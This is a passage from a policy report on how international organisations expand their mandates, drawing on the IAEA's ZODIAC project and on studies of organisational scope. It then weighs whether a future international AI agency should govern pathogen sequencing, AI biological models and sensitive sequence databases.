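Russia's representative supported the agency's work on zoonotic diseases but objected to parts of the text. He wanted to delete a paragraph on ZODIAC's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, because the panel had not been in the original plan and its members did not represent governments. South Africa's representative replied that the panel helped affirm that the agency's mandate covered zoonotic diseases, and that members had needed that reassurance. Pakistan's representative said that the panel would provide a second opinion. Russia's replied that it would be the 150th opinion, because the project already had 149 national coordinators.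 The committee kept the paragraph but changed "Appreciating" to "Taking note of".

Russia had the stronger argument about the mandate. Whether a charter covers a test is a legal and political question, while scientists can judge only whether the test works. The panel also first met in January 2023, four months after the debate, so it could not yet have reassured anyone. The members' own conduct is better evidence for the agency. They had adopted a resolution on ZODIAC without a vote, and no delegation proposed ending the project in the 2022 debate. The International Court of Justice treats such consistent practice as a sign that members accept a wider reading of a charter.

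### What the project has delivered

ZODIAC recruited laboratories quickly. Equipping them took longer, as the agency's own figures show.

| Date | National laboratories in the network | Laboratories equipped | Money given or pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 112 | No figure given | No figure given |
| September 2022 | 126 | Nearly 40 at various stages of receiving equipment | Almost €12 million |
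| September 2023 | Almost 130 | Nearly 40 | €13.7 million (June) |

The figures for 2022 come from the IAEA's *Zoonotic Disease Integrated Action (ZODIAC)*. A government could add a laboratory to the network just by nominating it, so the first column measures interest more than capacity. By September 2023, fewer than a third of the laboratories had received equipment from the project, and some of the packages were for PCR or blood tests rather than sequencing.

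Training was easier to provide because much of it was online. Almost 600 people from 94 countries attended one virtual course in February 2022, according to the IAEA's *ZODIAC Helps Lab Prepare for Early Detection of Future Pandemics* (2022). Far fewer received long practical training. That summer the first three fellows, from Indonesia, Senegal and Tunisia, finished three months of work on whole-genome sequencing at the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, near Vienna. The Senegalese fellow said his laboratory would receive the same sequencing equipment he had used there.

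A veterinary laboratory without its own sequencer can send samples to the agency's free sequencing service. The service uses Sanger sequencing, which reads a fairly short stretch of genetic code at a time. This is often enough to identify a strain, though not to follow every change in a virus. By February 2025, laboratories had submitted more than 9,600 samples, covering more than 70 animal diseases. About two-thirds of the samples were submitted after ZODIAC began.

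Later figures are harder to interpret. Naletoski (2025), an officer at the joint FAO and IAEA centre, put the total at about 12,000 that October. That would mean about 2,400 new samples in some eight months, whereas the average pace since ZODIAC's launch would have produced roughly 900. The laboratory's annual report to WOAH (2025) lists 491 new samples from laboratories in poorer settings. The two figures may cover different things, but the February total is safer to use.

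Naletoski also described a whole-genome service still under development. Local laboratories would extract the genetic material, a veterinary institute in Teramo, Italy, would sequence it, and users would get the results through a secure online platform. The agency has since begun preparing people to use such a system. The IAEA's *Regional Training Course on the Whole Genome Sequence Analysis* announced a course at Seibersdorf from 28 September to 2 October 2026 on a "recently established cloud environment" for analysing two bird viruses.

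Most of these figures count activities, so they show that laboratories wanted the help but not that outbreaks ended sooner because of it. The agency's magazine describes successes, such as Cameroon's discovery of bird flu in 2016, after which the authorities killed infected birds, halted the chicken trade and ended the outbreak. With no comparison, it is hard to know how much longer the discovery would have taken without the agency's help. A better test would compare how quickly similar laboratories detect outbreaks with and without the agency's equipment.

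### Service without control

ZODIAC expands the agency's services. A government chooses whether to nominate a laboratory, accept a machine or send a sample, and it can stop at any time. The 2020 resolution does not let the agency inspect biological laboratories or restrict what their scientists do.

Under the Statute, safeguards follow equipment supplied through the agency. A donated sequencing machine is equipment, so a determined lawyer could perhaps argue that the agency may ask to check that the recipient is not using it in a weapons programme. But such checks would cover only what the agency had supplied, and a state could avoid them by buying its own machine. Beyond its own assistance, the agency's safeguards concern atomic energy. Nor could it make help with sequencing conditional on wider inspections, because the Statute forbids it to attach conditions incompatible with the Statute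 itself.

The case does show that a mandate can drift when its boundary depends on a technique. The agency began with tests that used radioactive labels. Better tests then replaced those labels, and the same laboratories needed the new methods to go on diagnosing the same diseases. Sequencing was a natural addition, since it let them distinguish between the strains they had detected. Stopping at any of these points would have been silly, because a laboratory that kept using radioactive labels just to stay within a charter would have served farmers less well. But the nuclear agency now provides machines that have no nuclear component.

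This gradual change of technique is closer to mission creep than the launch of ZODIAC was. Members debated ZODIAC openly, though three months late, and wrote down the terms on which they accepted it.

This case gives little reason to expect powers of control to spread in the same way. Each step towards sequencing was easy because hardly anyone had a reason to object. Poorer countries received free training and equipment, donors decided how much to give, and everyone else paid almost nothing. But inspection would burden the states being inspected, and those with the most to hide would resist hardest. Many of the governments that let ZODIAC pass without a vote in Vienna have spent years in Geneva failing to agree on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

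The service could still make control easier to introduce later. The agency now has contacts in about 150 countries and knows where many of the sequencing machines are, which would be useful to any future inspectorate. But its staff would have good reason not to want to be inspectors. Laboratories send samples to get a diagnosis, and they might stop if they thought a sample could become evidence against their own government.

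## Estimating how likely expansion is

The IAEA took several decades to get from tests on farm animals to sequencing machines. Nobody can tell from one case how often bodies grow in this way. A designer who overestimates the risk may write a charter too restrictive for the body to do its job. Several political scientists have measured such growth, some across many organisations. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because they measured different things.

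### Why states reuse a body that fits badly

States often assign a new problem to an existing body even if a purpose-built one would suit the problem better. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, traced this kind of persistence to increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive than the alternatives. He took four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology and, following the economist Douglass North, applied them to institutions. All four apply to international agencies.

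Set-up costs favour an existing agency because its members have already negotiated its treaty and paid for its laboratories.

Learning effects come from practice. Inspectors with twenty years' experience know how to seal a sample so that neither side can dispute it, and what to do when a plant manager refuses to open a door. The staff of a new agency would have to learn much of this from their own mistakes.

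Coordination effects occur when a choice becomes more useful because others have also made it. Each member of the OPCW has a national office that prepares its declarations and receives inspectors. If states gave the OPCW another task, many of those offices could take it on, while a new agency might need almost 200 new offices.

Adaptive expectations are forecasts that people help to fulfil by acting on them. If most governments expect the existing agency to get a new task, they send it their experts and voluntary contributions. Supporters of a new body are then short of both, which seems to confirm the forecast.

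Pierson illustrates the combined effect with an urn, unrelated to Bostrom's, that starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with another of the same colour, so each draw affects the odds of all later ones. If the first three draws happen to be red, the urn then holds four red balls and one black, and the chance of drawing red has risen from one half to four fifths.

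The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that a bad choice matters only if someone could have avoided or corrected it. They argued that markets make such cases rare, because an investor who realises that a neglected technology will be better in the long run can make money by backing it. Pierson replied that nobody can patent an institution or raise venture capital for one. He added that competition is weaker in politics than in markets, that politicians have shorter time horizons, and that political rules usually favour the status quo. A government would have to pay for a better-suited agency now, while the savings might go to its successors decades later.

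### An invented comparison of costs

Suppose a new body costs 100 to found and 10 a year to run. Extending an old one costs 20, and the added work then costs 12 a year because the old body is less suited to it. With these invented numbers, extending the old body is cheaper in total for the first 40 years, despite the worse fit.

| Years after the decision | Total cost of a new body | Total cost of extending the old one |
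|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 200 | 140 |
| 40 | 500 | 500 |
| 50 | 600 | 620 |

The totals are equal when 100 + 10*t* = 20 + 12*t*, where *t* is the number of years, so the extension is cheaper until year 40.

Switching becomes even less attractive once states have extended the old body. At the start, founding a new one costs 80 more than the extension and saves 2 a year, so it pays for itself in 40 years. Ten years later, states can't recover the 20 they spent on the extension, and a new body would still cost 100 to found, so it would take 50 years from then to pay for itself.

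Governments also usually value a distant saving less than an immediate one. At an annual discount rate *r*, a saving of 2 a year for ever is worth 2 ÷ *r* today. That exceeds the initial difference of 80 only if *r* is below 2.5 per cent. At 3 per cent the saving is worth about 67, so on cost alone the new body would never be the better choice.

But the calculation includes only what states spend on the two bodies. A poor fit could also lead to missed violations or late warnings. Since the extension saves 60 over ten years, mistakes costing member states more than 6 a year would make the new body the better choice within the decade. Finance ministries may give the founding cost too much weight, because it appears in the next budget while losses from mistakes are hard to estimate in advance.

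The old body's original work may also suffer if its senior staff are busy with the new task. But negotiations to found a new body may take years or fail, leaving nobody to manage the danger.

These mechanisms help predict which body will get a task once states have decided to assign it to one, but they are less useful for predicting how often states will decide to do so. Path dependence can even prevent growth, since members and staff who are used to one field may resist taking on another. *Global Governance Unbound* (2024), a study of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), notes that for this reason some scholars expect international bodies to change little except after a major shock.

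### Who pushes a body to grow

In their 2004 book *Rules for the World*, Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore gave an influential account of how staff drive an organisation's growth. They argued that officials with an ambitious task soon find they cannot finish it inside "the narrow compartments in which we place them". An official sent to reduce malaria, for example, may end up worrying about drains and housing. On this account, conscientious staff are enough to make a body grow. Other scholars add self-interest, because a growing organisation offers its staff safer jobs and more important work.

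The head of a body may affect its expansion more than its ordinary staff do. *Moving beyond Mandates* (2024) traces how the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which the UN created in 1965 with no environmental role, came to work on climate change. William Draper, a former Wall Street banker who led it from 1986 to 1993, saw the environment as a source of future business and set up its first environmental unit. His successor, the environmentalist James Gustave Speth, arrived with a plan to reorient the programme, which its board of member states endorsed in 1996. A new international fund for the environment also helped, paying UNDP more than $150 million between 1994 and 1997.

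The chapter concludes that the heads of UNDP decided whether to expand and then lobbied governments to agree. It also argues that heads consider the money available, the link to existing work and their own sense of duty, and it disputes the common assumption that international officials always want to expand. The evidence includes more than fifty interviews but no records of private meetings between UNDP and governments, so some of the ideas credited to the heads may have come from a member state.

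Officials can also expand into a field they know little about by recruiting experts in it. UNESCO, the UN organisation for education, science and culture, had no expertise in bioethics (the study of moral questions in medicine and biology), and the subject was closer to the work of other organisations. The political scientist Annabelle Littoz-Monnet argues that UNESCO's officials nevertheless took the lead by bringing in outside experts. These experts could do work that the staff could not, and their reputations gave that work authority. They also kept a potentially controversial subject from becoming political. UNESCO's members later adopted declarations on the human genome in 1997 and on bioethics in 2005.

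Littoz-Monnet's account applies only when governments are not already deadlocked over the subject. Like UNESCO, WHO and, to a lesser extent, the FAO expanded into bioethics, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *How International Bureaucrats Shape Bioethics*. Anyone designing a science body should take expansion through expert panels seriously, because such bodies routinely appoint panels, and members may cite one to defend a wider mandate, as one member did with ZODIAC's panel.

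Other scholars think powerful member states have the most influence, since they can push a body into a field or keep it out. In the early 2000s the United States pressed the World Bank to do more about the environment. In 2002 it succeeded in having José Bustani, the first head of the OPCW, removed. *Moving beyond Mandates* says he was removed because he insisted that the OPCW inspect the United States as thoroughly as other members, while the American government accused him of mismanagement.

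Staff and states can also both want a body to expand. Until 1990 the International Organization for Migration mainly arranged transport and medical checks for migrants and refugees. When Iraq invaded Kuwait that year, many foreign workers were stranded in the region. The UN's refugee agency offered to lead the response, but the migration organisation was eager to do it and the United States enlisted its help. It evacuated people, and later worked in other emergencies such as the Libyan civil war of 2011 and the West African Ebola epidemic. Its vague charter and its dependence on project funding made this growth easier.

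### Evidence from job advertisements

If staff expand a body's work on their own, it should grow towards the problems they notice, whichever state leads the body. If governments direct the growth, it should follow their instructions or their money. *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, a working paper by Liu from February 2026, tested these ideas with 630,500 job advertisements that 234 organisations posted between 2007 and 2024.

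A job advertisement describes the tasks a new employee will do, some of which may never appear in an official report. Liu sorted 3,106 advertisements by hand into 27 subjects, such as health and trade, and used them to train a language model that sorted the rest. When an advertisement covered several subjects, Liu divided the job equally among them. Liu then averaged these shares across all of an organisation's advertisements to get the share of its new work devoted to each subject.

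Liu then studied two events that suddenly drew more attention to a subject: the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 for AI, and the 2015 negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement for climate change. Liu used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in organisations that an event could affect with the change in a control group. For AI, the control group was 24 organisations whose concerns were remote from AI, including an African bureau for animal resources. If the first group's share of AI work rose by 10 percentage points and the control group's rose by 2, the estimated effect would be 8 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the event, and Liu found that their trends were generally similar beforehand.

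Liu also divided the affected organisations by whether their leading member, defined as the one with the largest economy, had made the subject a priority. Liu generally counted it as a priority if that state mentioned it more often in its speeches to the UN General Assembly.

| Event | Organisations | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | Leading member made AI a priority | Focus on AI and telecommunications up 23.7 percentage points |
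| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | Leading member did not | No significant change |
| Paris negotiations, 2015 | Leading member made climate a priority | New staff's climate work up 27.5 per cent, or about 121 extra climate staff per organisation |
| Paris negotiations, 2015 | Leading member did not | No significant change |
| Donald Trump's election, November 2016 | Development bodies led by the United States | Focus on climate down 26.14 percentage points within a year |
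| Donald Trump's election, November 2016 | All bodies led by the United States | Down 8.61 percentage points, not statistically significant |

Liu concludes that organisations expand into a new subject only when their leading member cares about it, and contract when that member loses interest. The AI effect was also stronger where the leading member was far richer than the other powerful members.

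Officials seem to make these changes without waiting for orders. Liu compared the advertisements of 90 organisations with records of earmarked contributions, which donors restrict to a particular purpose. Extra climate money did not predict more climate work one, two or three years later. In interviews, 14 current or former staff described senior officials trying to anticipate what their most important member would want. So staff take the initiative, but mostly in directions they expect a powerful state to reward.

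They sometimes misjudge what that state wants. A leading member can care about a problem and still want a different organisation to deal with it. The Biden administration, for example, supported international cooperation on climate, but in 2023 a senior US Treasury official said that the IMF should not be "experts on climate issues".

The size of the AI effect is uncertain. Jobs about AI were too rare to analyse alone, so Liu combined them with telecommunications jobs, and much of the increase may be ordinary digital work. Liu also made exceptions for the United States, China and Indonesia, which mentioned AI in their speeches but did not, in Liu's judgement, favour general international cooperation on it. The American exception matters most. The United States has the largest economy in every organisation it belongs to, so the exception puts many worldwide bodies in the group that Liu expected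 not to grow. Several of the organisations that Liu names as growing are European, so the result may partly reflect Europe's interest in regulating AI.

The contraction finding is less secure than the expansion finding because it is clear only for development bodies. The climate estimate for organisations whose leading member was indifferent is imprecise, so the finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a moderate increase.

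Job advertisements also have limits as a measure. They cover only new staff, although Liu argues that contracts in these organisations are short enough for new jobs to resemble the whole workforce fairly soon. The data show each subject's share of advertisements, so one subject's share can fall just because another subject has grown. Very small secretariats rarely advertise. The most important limit for a designer is that the data cannot separate service expansion from control expansion, because a body can advertise for a biologist without having gained any power over biology.

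Work that this measure counts as outside an agency's core mandate is not necessarily mandate expansion. About 60 per cent of the IAEA's advertised work concerned energy, and Liu counts the other 40 per cent, on subjects such as health, the environment and agriculture, as outside the core mandate. But the agency's Statute already covers health, so much of that work is not expansion.

### Formal scope over sixty years

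Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, followed 76 organisations, including the IAEA, from 1950 to 2010. For each year, they used legal, financial and organisational evidence to record which of 25 policy areas states had formally authorised each organisation to handle.

They divided the organisations into two types. General-purpose organisations, such as the European Union, have open-ended aims and usually serve a small group of countries with similar cultures or histories. Task-specific organisations have a defined problem to solve and admit almost any state it affects. A dedicated body for one science would normally be task-specific.

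| | General-purpose | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Average policy areas added per year | 0.185 | 0.022 |
| Average added over the whole period | 6.2 | About 1 |
| Median number of member states | 10 | 110 |

At these rates, a general-purpose organisation adds a policy area about every five years and a task-specific one about every 45 years. Hooghe and colleagues attribute the difference to what members agree to when they join. Countries that trust one another can leave their organisation's aims open and add to them as problems arise. An article in the EU's treaties, for example, lets members create powers the treaties had not provided. Governments with little in common will cooperate only if they know in advance what they are agreeing to, so they specify the task and seldom widen it.

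This explanation is plausible, but the averages do not prove it. Organisations were not assigned to the two types at random, and states that wanted an organisation to grow may have chosen to write an open-ended treaty for that reason. For forecasting, the cause matters less than the pattern, which is large and covers six decades.

The two studies are compatible because an organisation's staff can change what they do while its formal responsibilities stay the same. Liu points to UNESCO, which has been formally responsible for education since it was founded, even though education has made up a shrinking share of its advertised work. The formal measure also misses growth within a policy area, such as the OPCW gaining the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks.

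### The IMF's research and lending

The IMF lends to countries that cannot pay for imports or service their foreign debts. *Global Governance Unbound* tests whether it has moved into other subjects, using 3,571 papers that its staff published between 2004 and 2018. A program grouped pages with similar wording into 502 topics. The number of topics per year fluctuated for about a decade, then rose steadily from 2016. Four of the 502 topics were about climate change and five were about gender. Both subjects were rare before 2015 and became more common afterwards.

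The writing about them also changed. Before 2015, the word "climate" usually appeared near words such as "business" and "investment" because the writers were discussing the business climate. Later it appeared near "mitigation" and "adaptation", which are terms from climate policy.

The study also examined IMF lending to 106 countries from 2000 to 2019. After 2015, countries were more likely to get a loan if damage from climate disasters had increased, and less likely if gender inequality had worsened. Before 2015, countries where gender inequality had worsened were more likely to get one. The study concluded overall that the IMF had "moderately expanded" its scope.

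"Moderately" seems right, since none of the nine climate and gender topics took up more than a few per cent of the pages in any year. The lending results are weaker evidence because they show that loans followed a different pattern after 2015, but not that IMF officials deliberately rewarded progress on gender equality. The researchers also chose 2015 as the dividing line after seeing when the topics became common in the papers, which makes it easier to find a change by chance.

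There is some evidence that the new subjects displaced old ones. The total amount of text stayed about the same while the number of topics grew, so the IMF's traditional subjects probably got less space. An IMF interviewee told Liu that climate economists were taking posts that would once have gone to traditional macroeconomists. Even voluntary services are therefore likely to take some resources from the original mission, unless new money pays for them.

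### A base rate for a dedicated science body

A base rate is how often something happens in similar cases, before anyone considers the details of the case at hand. No study gives a base rate for science bodies alone. The closest figure is the 0.022 policy areas a year that Hooghe and colleagues found for task-specific organisations.

If additions come independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.022*t*). This gives roughly 20 per cent over ten years, 36 per cent over twenty and 48 per cent over thirty. If a few organisations made most of the additions, the chance for a typical one is lower. If some organisations dropped a policy area while adding another, the average rate understates how often organisations add areas. These percentages cover expansion into any new area, so the chance that a body will expand into one particular area, such as health,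 is smaller unless its work is already connected to that area.

A designer should adjust the figure for the specific body. Hooghe and colleagues expect a task-specific organisation to widen its scope only when its problem spills into other areas. Such spillover is more likely for a technology used in almost every industry than for railway standards. Liu's results suggest a higher estimate when the member with the largest economy wants action on a neighbouring problem, and a lower one when that member is hostile or indifferent.

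Service expansion is much more common than the formal figure implies, though nobody has measured its rate for bodies of this kind. The IAEA, UNDP and the IMF all moved into neighbouring subjects, but scholars tend to study organisations that grew, so these cases exaggerate how typical such expansion is. Even so, the job advertisements show that many organisations have staff working outside the organisation's core subjects. The founders of a science body should expect its staff to be offering some help in a neighbouring field within a decade or two.

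Control expansion into another science appears to be rare. The IAEA and the OPCW have operated for a combined total of about 98 years, and neither has gained the power to inspect another science. But two bodies are a very small sample. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Treating each year of a body's operation as a trial gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent a year, or roughly one chance in four over a decade.

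In the same 98 years, the two agencies gained major new powers of control within their own fields at least three times: through the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, the Model Additional Protocol in 1997 and the OPCW's vote on naming attackers in 2018. That is about once every 33 years. Judging by this small record, a science body is more likely to gain new powers over the states and companies it already inspects than to start inspecting a second science.

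## Judging whether pathogen sequencing belongs under an AI agency

No international AI agency exists, so nobody has had to decide whether one should be responsible for pathogen sequencing. If states create one, the question could come up early, because developers already train some AI models on genetic sequences and governments worry that such models might help someone design a dangerous virus. A diplomat might reasonably suggest that the agency inspecting the models should also control the sequences used to train them.

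Suppose the AI agency can inspect very large computing clusters and the training runs on them, as MIRI's draft would allow, and a member proposes adding pathogen sequencing to its mandate. The test used here to judge that proposal was devised for this report. It doesn't appear in any treaty, and no government has adopted it.

### Seven questions for any extension

1. Is the danger the same, or does one danger contribute to the other? It is not enough that both fields are frightening.
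2. Is there a shared thing to watch? Inspectors need an object, such as a chip, a shipment or a set of records.
3. Do the staff's skills carry over?
4. Does the verification method carry over? A chemist can learn biology, but weighing a stockpile proves little about organisms that multiply.
5. Is there already a competent body, or one that states are close to creating?
6. What useful work would the extension burden, and who does that work?
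7. Have the affected states agreed?

Some answers matter more than others. If the dangers are unrelated, the extension has no purpose. Without the agreement of the affected states, new powers of control will have no effect in practice, though a service can start with whichever states want it. The answers about objects, skills and methods show whether extending the existing agency would be cheaper than creating a new one. An agency that needs new inspectors, using new methods on new objects, saves its members little more than the cost of a headquarters. A heavy burden on useful work can be enough reason to reject the extension, even when every other answer favours it.

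### How states govern biology now

The BWC still has no verification system, 25 years after talks on one failed. Its working group is preparing recommendations in seven areas, including verification and help with peaceful research, for a review conference in 2027. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a charity that works on weapons of mass destruction, describes measurable progress in August on a mechanism for scientific advice. Delegates remained divided over transfers of biological materials, technology and expertise. Some wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse exports that could help a weapons programme. An AI agency that restricted genetic data would face this dispute too.

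*Biological weapons* (2025), from the disarmament blog The Trench, analyses the group's October 2025 draft report, which contained detailed plans for a scientific advice mechanism and for a cooperation and assistance mechanism with its own fund. The draft left verification to a possible further working group. The chair had hoped to finish in December 2025, but delegates were still negotiating in August 2026. The Trench expects members to go on building separate mechanisms beyond the 2027 review conference, and most likely beyond the next one, in 2032. On that schedule, a biological agency with inspectors could be a decade away.

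WHO's members have gone further on sharing genetic data, though they have not finished either. In May 2025 they adopted a Pandemic Agreement but postponed its most disputed part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries that find a pathogen with pandemic potential would quickly share samples and sequences, and would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. According to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the agreement, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its production in a pandemic emergency, donating at least half of that share.

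Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) missed their original deadline of May 2026. Their ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text, and the new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). They plan three more rounds between January and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). No country can sign the agreement until they finish (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). The United States will probably stay outside in any case, because it says its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026.

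Much of the argument is about who may see the sequences. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, rich countries wanted to let people use sequences anonymously. Poorer countries would then be unable to find out which companies had used their data and claim a share of the vaccines. Anonymous access also makes security worse, because the people running a database can't spot suspicious users without knowing who is using it. The registration that poorer countries want for fairness would therefore help with security too.

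Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the campaign group Third World Network, reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that negotiators at the September round discussed which laboratories and databases would take part and how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. They also asked WHO's staff for a paper on how the organisation might formally recognise sequence databases. If an AI agency claimed authority over the same databases now, it would reopen questions that WHO member states have spent more than a year trying to settle.

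DNA synthesis has no international regulator. Many suppliers screen their customers and check each order against lists of dangerous sequences. Members of the main industry consortium are usually said to hold about 80 per cent of the market. Governments have been slow to require screening. In 2024 the United States issued a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and officials missed the 90-day deadline. Britain relies on voluntary guidance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require screening in the EU.

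### Kazakhstan's proposed agency

The most developed plan for a biological body comes from Kazakhstan. In 2020, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety that would be based on the BWC and accountable to the UN Security Council. Other governments could not tell whether he meant a body to serve the treaty or another health agency alongside WHO.

Kazakhstan has since tied the plan more closely to the treaty. Its *Updated concept paper on an International Agency for Biological Security (IABS)* (2024) replaced "safety" with "security" in the agency's name because other states preferred it. Safety in this field mostly means preventing accidents, while security also covers theft and deliberate misuse. The change may matter less in Astana than in Geneva, since Kazakh and Russian each use one word for both. In February 2026 Kazakh diplomats again called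 for an agency for biological "safety", according to the English text of the government's *Kazakhstan Presents Priorities at High-Level Segments of UN Human Rights Council*.

The agency would start mainly with services. It would collect the yearly reports that BWC members exchange, match requests for help with offers, run a voluntary fund and host a panel of scientific advisers. According to the concept paper, verification will take longer to negotiate because so many facilities handle biological agents, most have legitimate uses, and the science changes quickly. The paper suggests that members agree in principle to give the agency the job of verification and work out the details later, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members did with the IAEA.

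The nuclear comparison is imperfect because the IAEA had run safeguards for years before that treaty, so states knew what they were agreeing to. A new biological agency would have no such record. But Kazakhstan's *Possible elements of a Draft Statute of an International Agency* (2024) openly sets out the agency's eventual expansion. Staff may plan and prepare for verification, but they may not begin until BWC members adopt an annex defining it, and even then they must avoid undue intrusion into permitted work. The agency's head must also keep in contact with other organisations, and the draft lists the IAEA's ZODIAC project, which helps laboratories with sequencing, as one of these partners.

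In November 2024 a UN General Assembly committee adopted, without a vote, a Kazakh resolution encouraging the BWC working group to consider "the possibility" of such an agency. Agreeing to consider a possibility did not commit any state to creating one, and several governments explained their reservations at the time. The Trench therefore overstates the result when it concludes that all states have accepted the need for an international organisation. The EU thought it premature to endorse one solution. Switzerland wanted the working group to decide, and Singapore added that the body's technical staff must be free from outside interference. The United States said it envisaged "a self-governing organization that supports the implementation of the BWC", with a mandate distinct from those of existing biological and health organisations.

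### President Trump's verification proposal

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he would meet other leaders about it, according to NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025). The speech was a surprise because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades.

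Experts disagreed over how seriously to take Trump's remarks on bioweapons at the UN. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that he spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised BWC members to stop analysing the details and use the political opening. The White House has few staff to follow up. Its biosecurity team fell from about 30 under President Biden to a handful, some part-time or on loan, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article.

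The plan uses AI only as a tool for checking compliance with a biological treaty, so it isn't a reason to combine AI and biological governance, though it is sometimes taken as one. A tax office doesn't become an AI agency by using AI to find fraud. The software might search members' reports, scientific papers and trade records for signs of a hidden programme, but someone would still have to persuade governments to supply honest records and let inspectors follow up suspicious results.

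An AI agency could usefully test the software. Russia or China would have little reason to trust a system built in the United States, and an independent test of its error rate might help. The agency would already have the skills to do the testing, and BWC members could decline the service.

### Four activities, four answers

"Pathogen sequencing" is too broad a term for the test. People who want an AI agency to cover it may mean AI models trained on pathogen data, databases that hold the most sensitive sequences, customers' orders to DNA suppliers, or the machines and laboratories that read genetic code.

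| Question | AI models | Sensitive databases | Synthesis orders | Machines and laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger linked? | Yes, directly | Yes, for a small share of the data | Yes | Only weakly |
| Is there a shared thing to watch? | Yes, the training run | Only data used in a monitored run | No | No |
| Do skills carry over? | Mostly | Partly | Partly, for testing software | No |
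| Does the method carry over? | For large models | No | No | No |
| Who is already competent? | No international body | Database operators and, in future, perhaps WHO | National regulators in some countries | Health and veterinary bodies |
| What would control burden? | Design of medicines and vaccines | Research and outbreak tracking | Routine laboratory work | Diagnosis and outbreak tracking |
| Have states agreed? | They could in the founding treaty | No | No | No |
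| Verdict | Include | Check use in training only | Keep separate, share information | Exclude |

### AI models trained on pathogen data

Two kinds of AI model matter here. Chatbots and other language models can explain biology. Biological design tools learn from genetic or protein data and can propose new molecules, which makes them useful for designing medicines.

People who study the danger disagree about its size. Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), by a commission of former American policymakers, holds that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen. Experts in the Washington Post article that UNN summarises stress that a significant barrier remains between a digital design and a working organism. Both can be right, since someone with good guidance still needs practical skill and a laboratory.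 Either way, the link to AI is direct, because the model provides the help.

The agency would also be well placed to act, because its inspectors would already see the code and data for large training runs. They could check whether a developer had used restricted pathogen data, and they could test the finished model. The agency would need some biologists, but far fewer than a biological inspectorate would.

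Small models are harder to cover, because an agency that watched only the largest training runs would miss them. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released Evo 2, a model trained on the genetic code of a wide range of organisms. Training it took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. But the original Evo, from 2024, took roughly a hundredth as many, which sixteen H100 chips could perform in a few weeks.

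One answer is to set a lower computing threshold for biological models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A threshold a thousand times lower covers many more academic groups, most of them working on medicine, so crossing it should probably trigger a report, and perhaps a test, rather than a ban.

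On balance, these models belong under the agency. Its founders should say so in the original charter, because the models are AI systems and a later argument over whether they count as biology would waste time. The agency's power should cover only the models and the data used to train them.

### Access to sensitive databases

Restricting a model's training data is one way to keep it from learning something dangerous. The developers of Evo 2 did this voluntarily, leaving out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. But once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, other people can train it further on the missing data.

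Researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University have therefore proposed controls on the data itself. Their scheme of Biosecurity Data Levels, published in *Science* in February 2026, is modelled on the graded safety levels for laboratories. Nearly all biological data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to a narrow class of data that connects a virus's genetic code to dangerous properties, such as how easily it spreads between people. Scientists could use such data only after identity checks and inside secure computing systems. The scheme is aimed mainly at new data, because nobody can recall files that are already public.

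This narrowness is the proposal's main strength. Health officials tracking an outbreak need raw sequences from patients within days. Experiments that measure what many changes do to a virus are much rarer, and a model can learn more from them about which changes matter. Controls on the experimental results would not affect most outbreak tracking.

The main difficulty is deciding which datasets belong in the narrow class. This requires virologists, who must weigh a dataset's value for vaccines against its value to an attacker. An AI agency could improve the classification by telling them whether adding a dataset makes a model more capable. But the agency could not judge the medical value, and it has no way to track a file that someone copies in a country without large computing clusters.

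Countries have also not consented to putting pathogen sequencing under an AI agency. They have not even agreed on whether users of shared sequences must identify themselves. If poorer countries came to believe that a security agency, perhaps one dominated by the United States and China, controlled access to data from their own patients, they might share less. That would weaken the early warning of outbreaks that protects everyone, including the countries most worried about AI.

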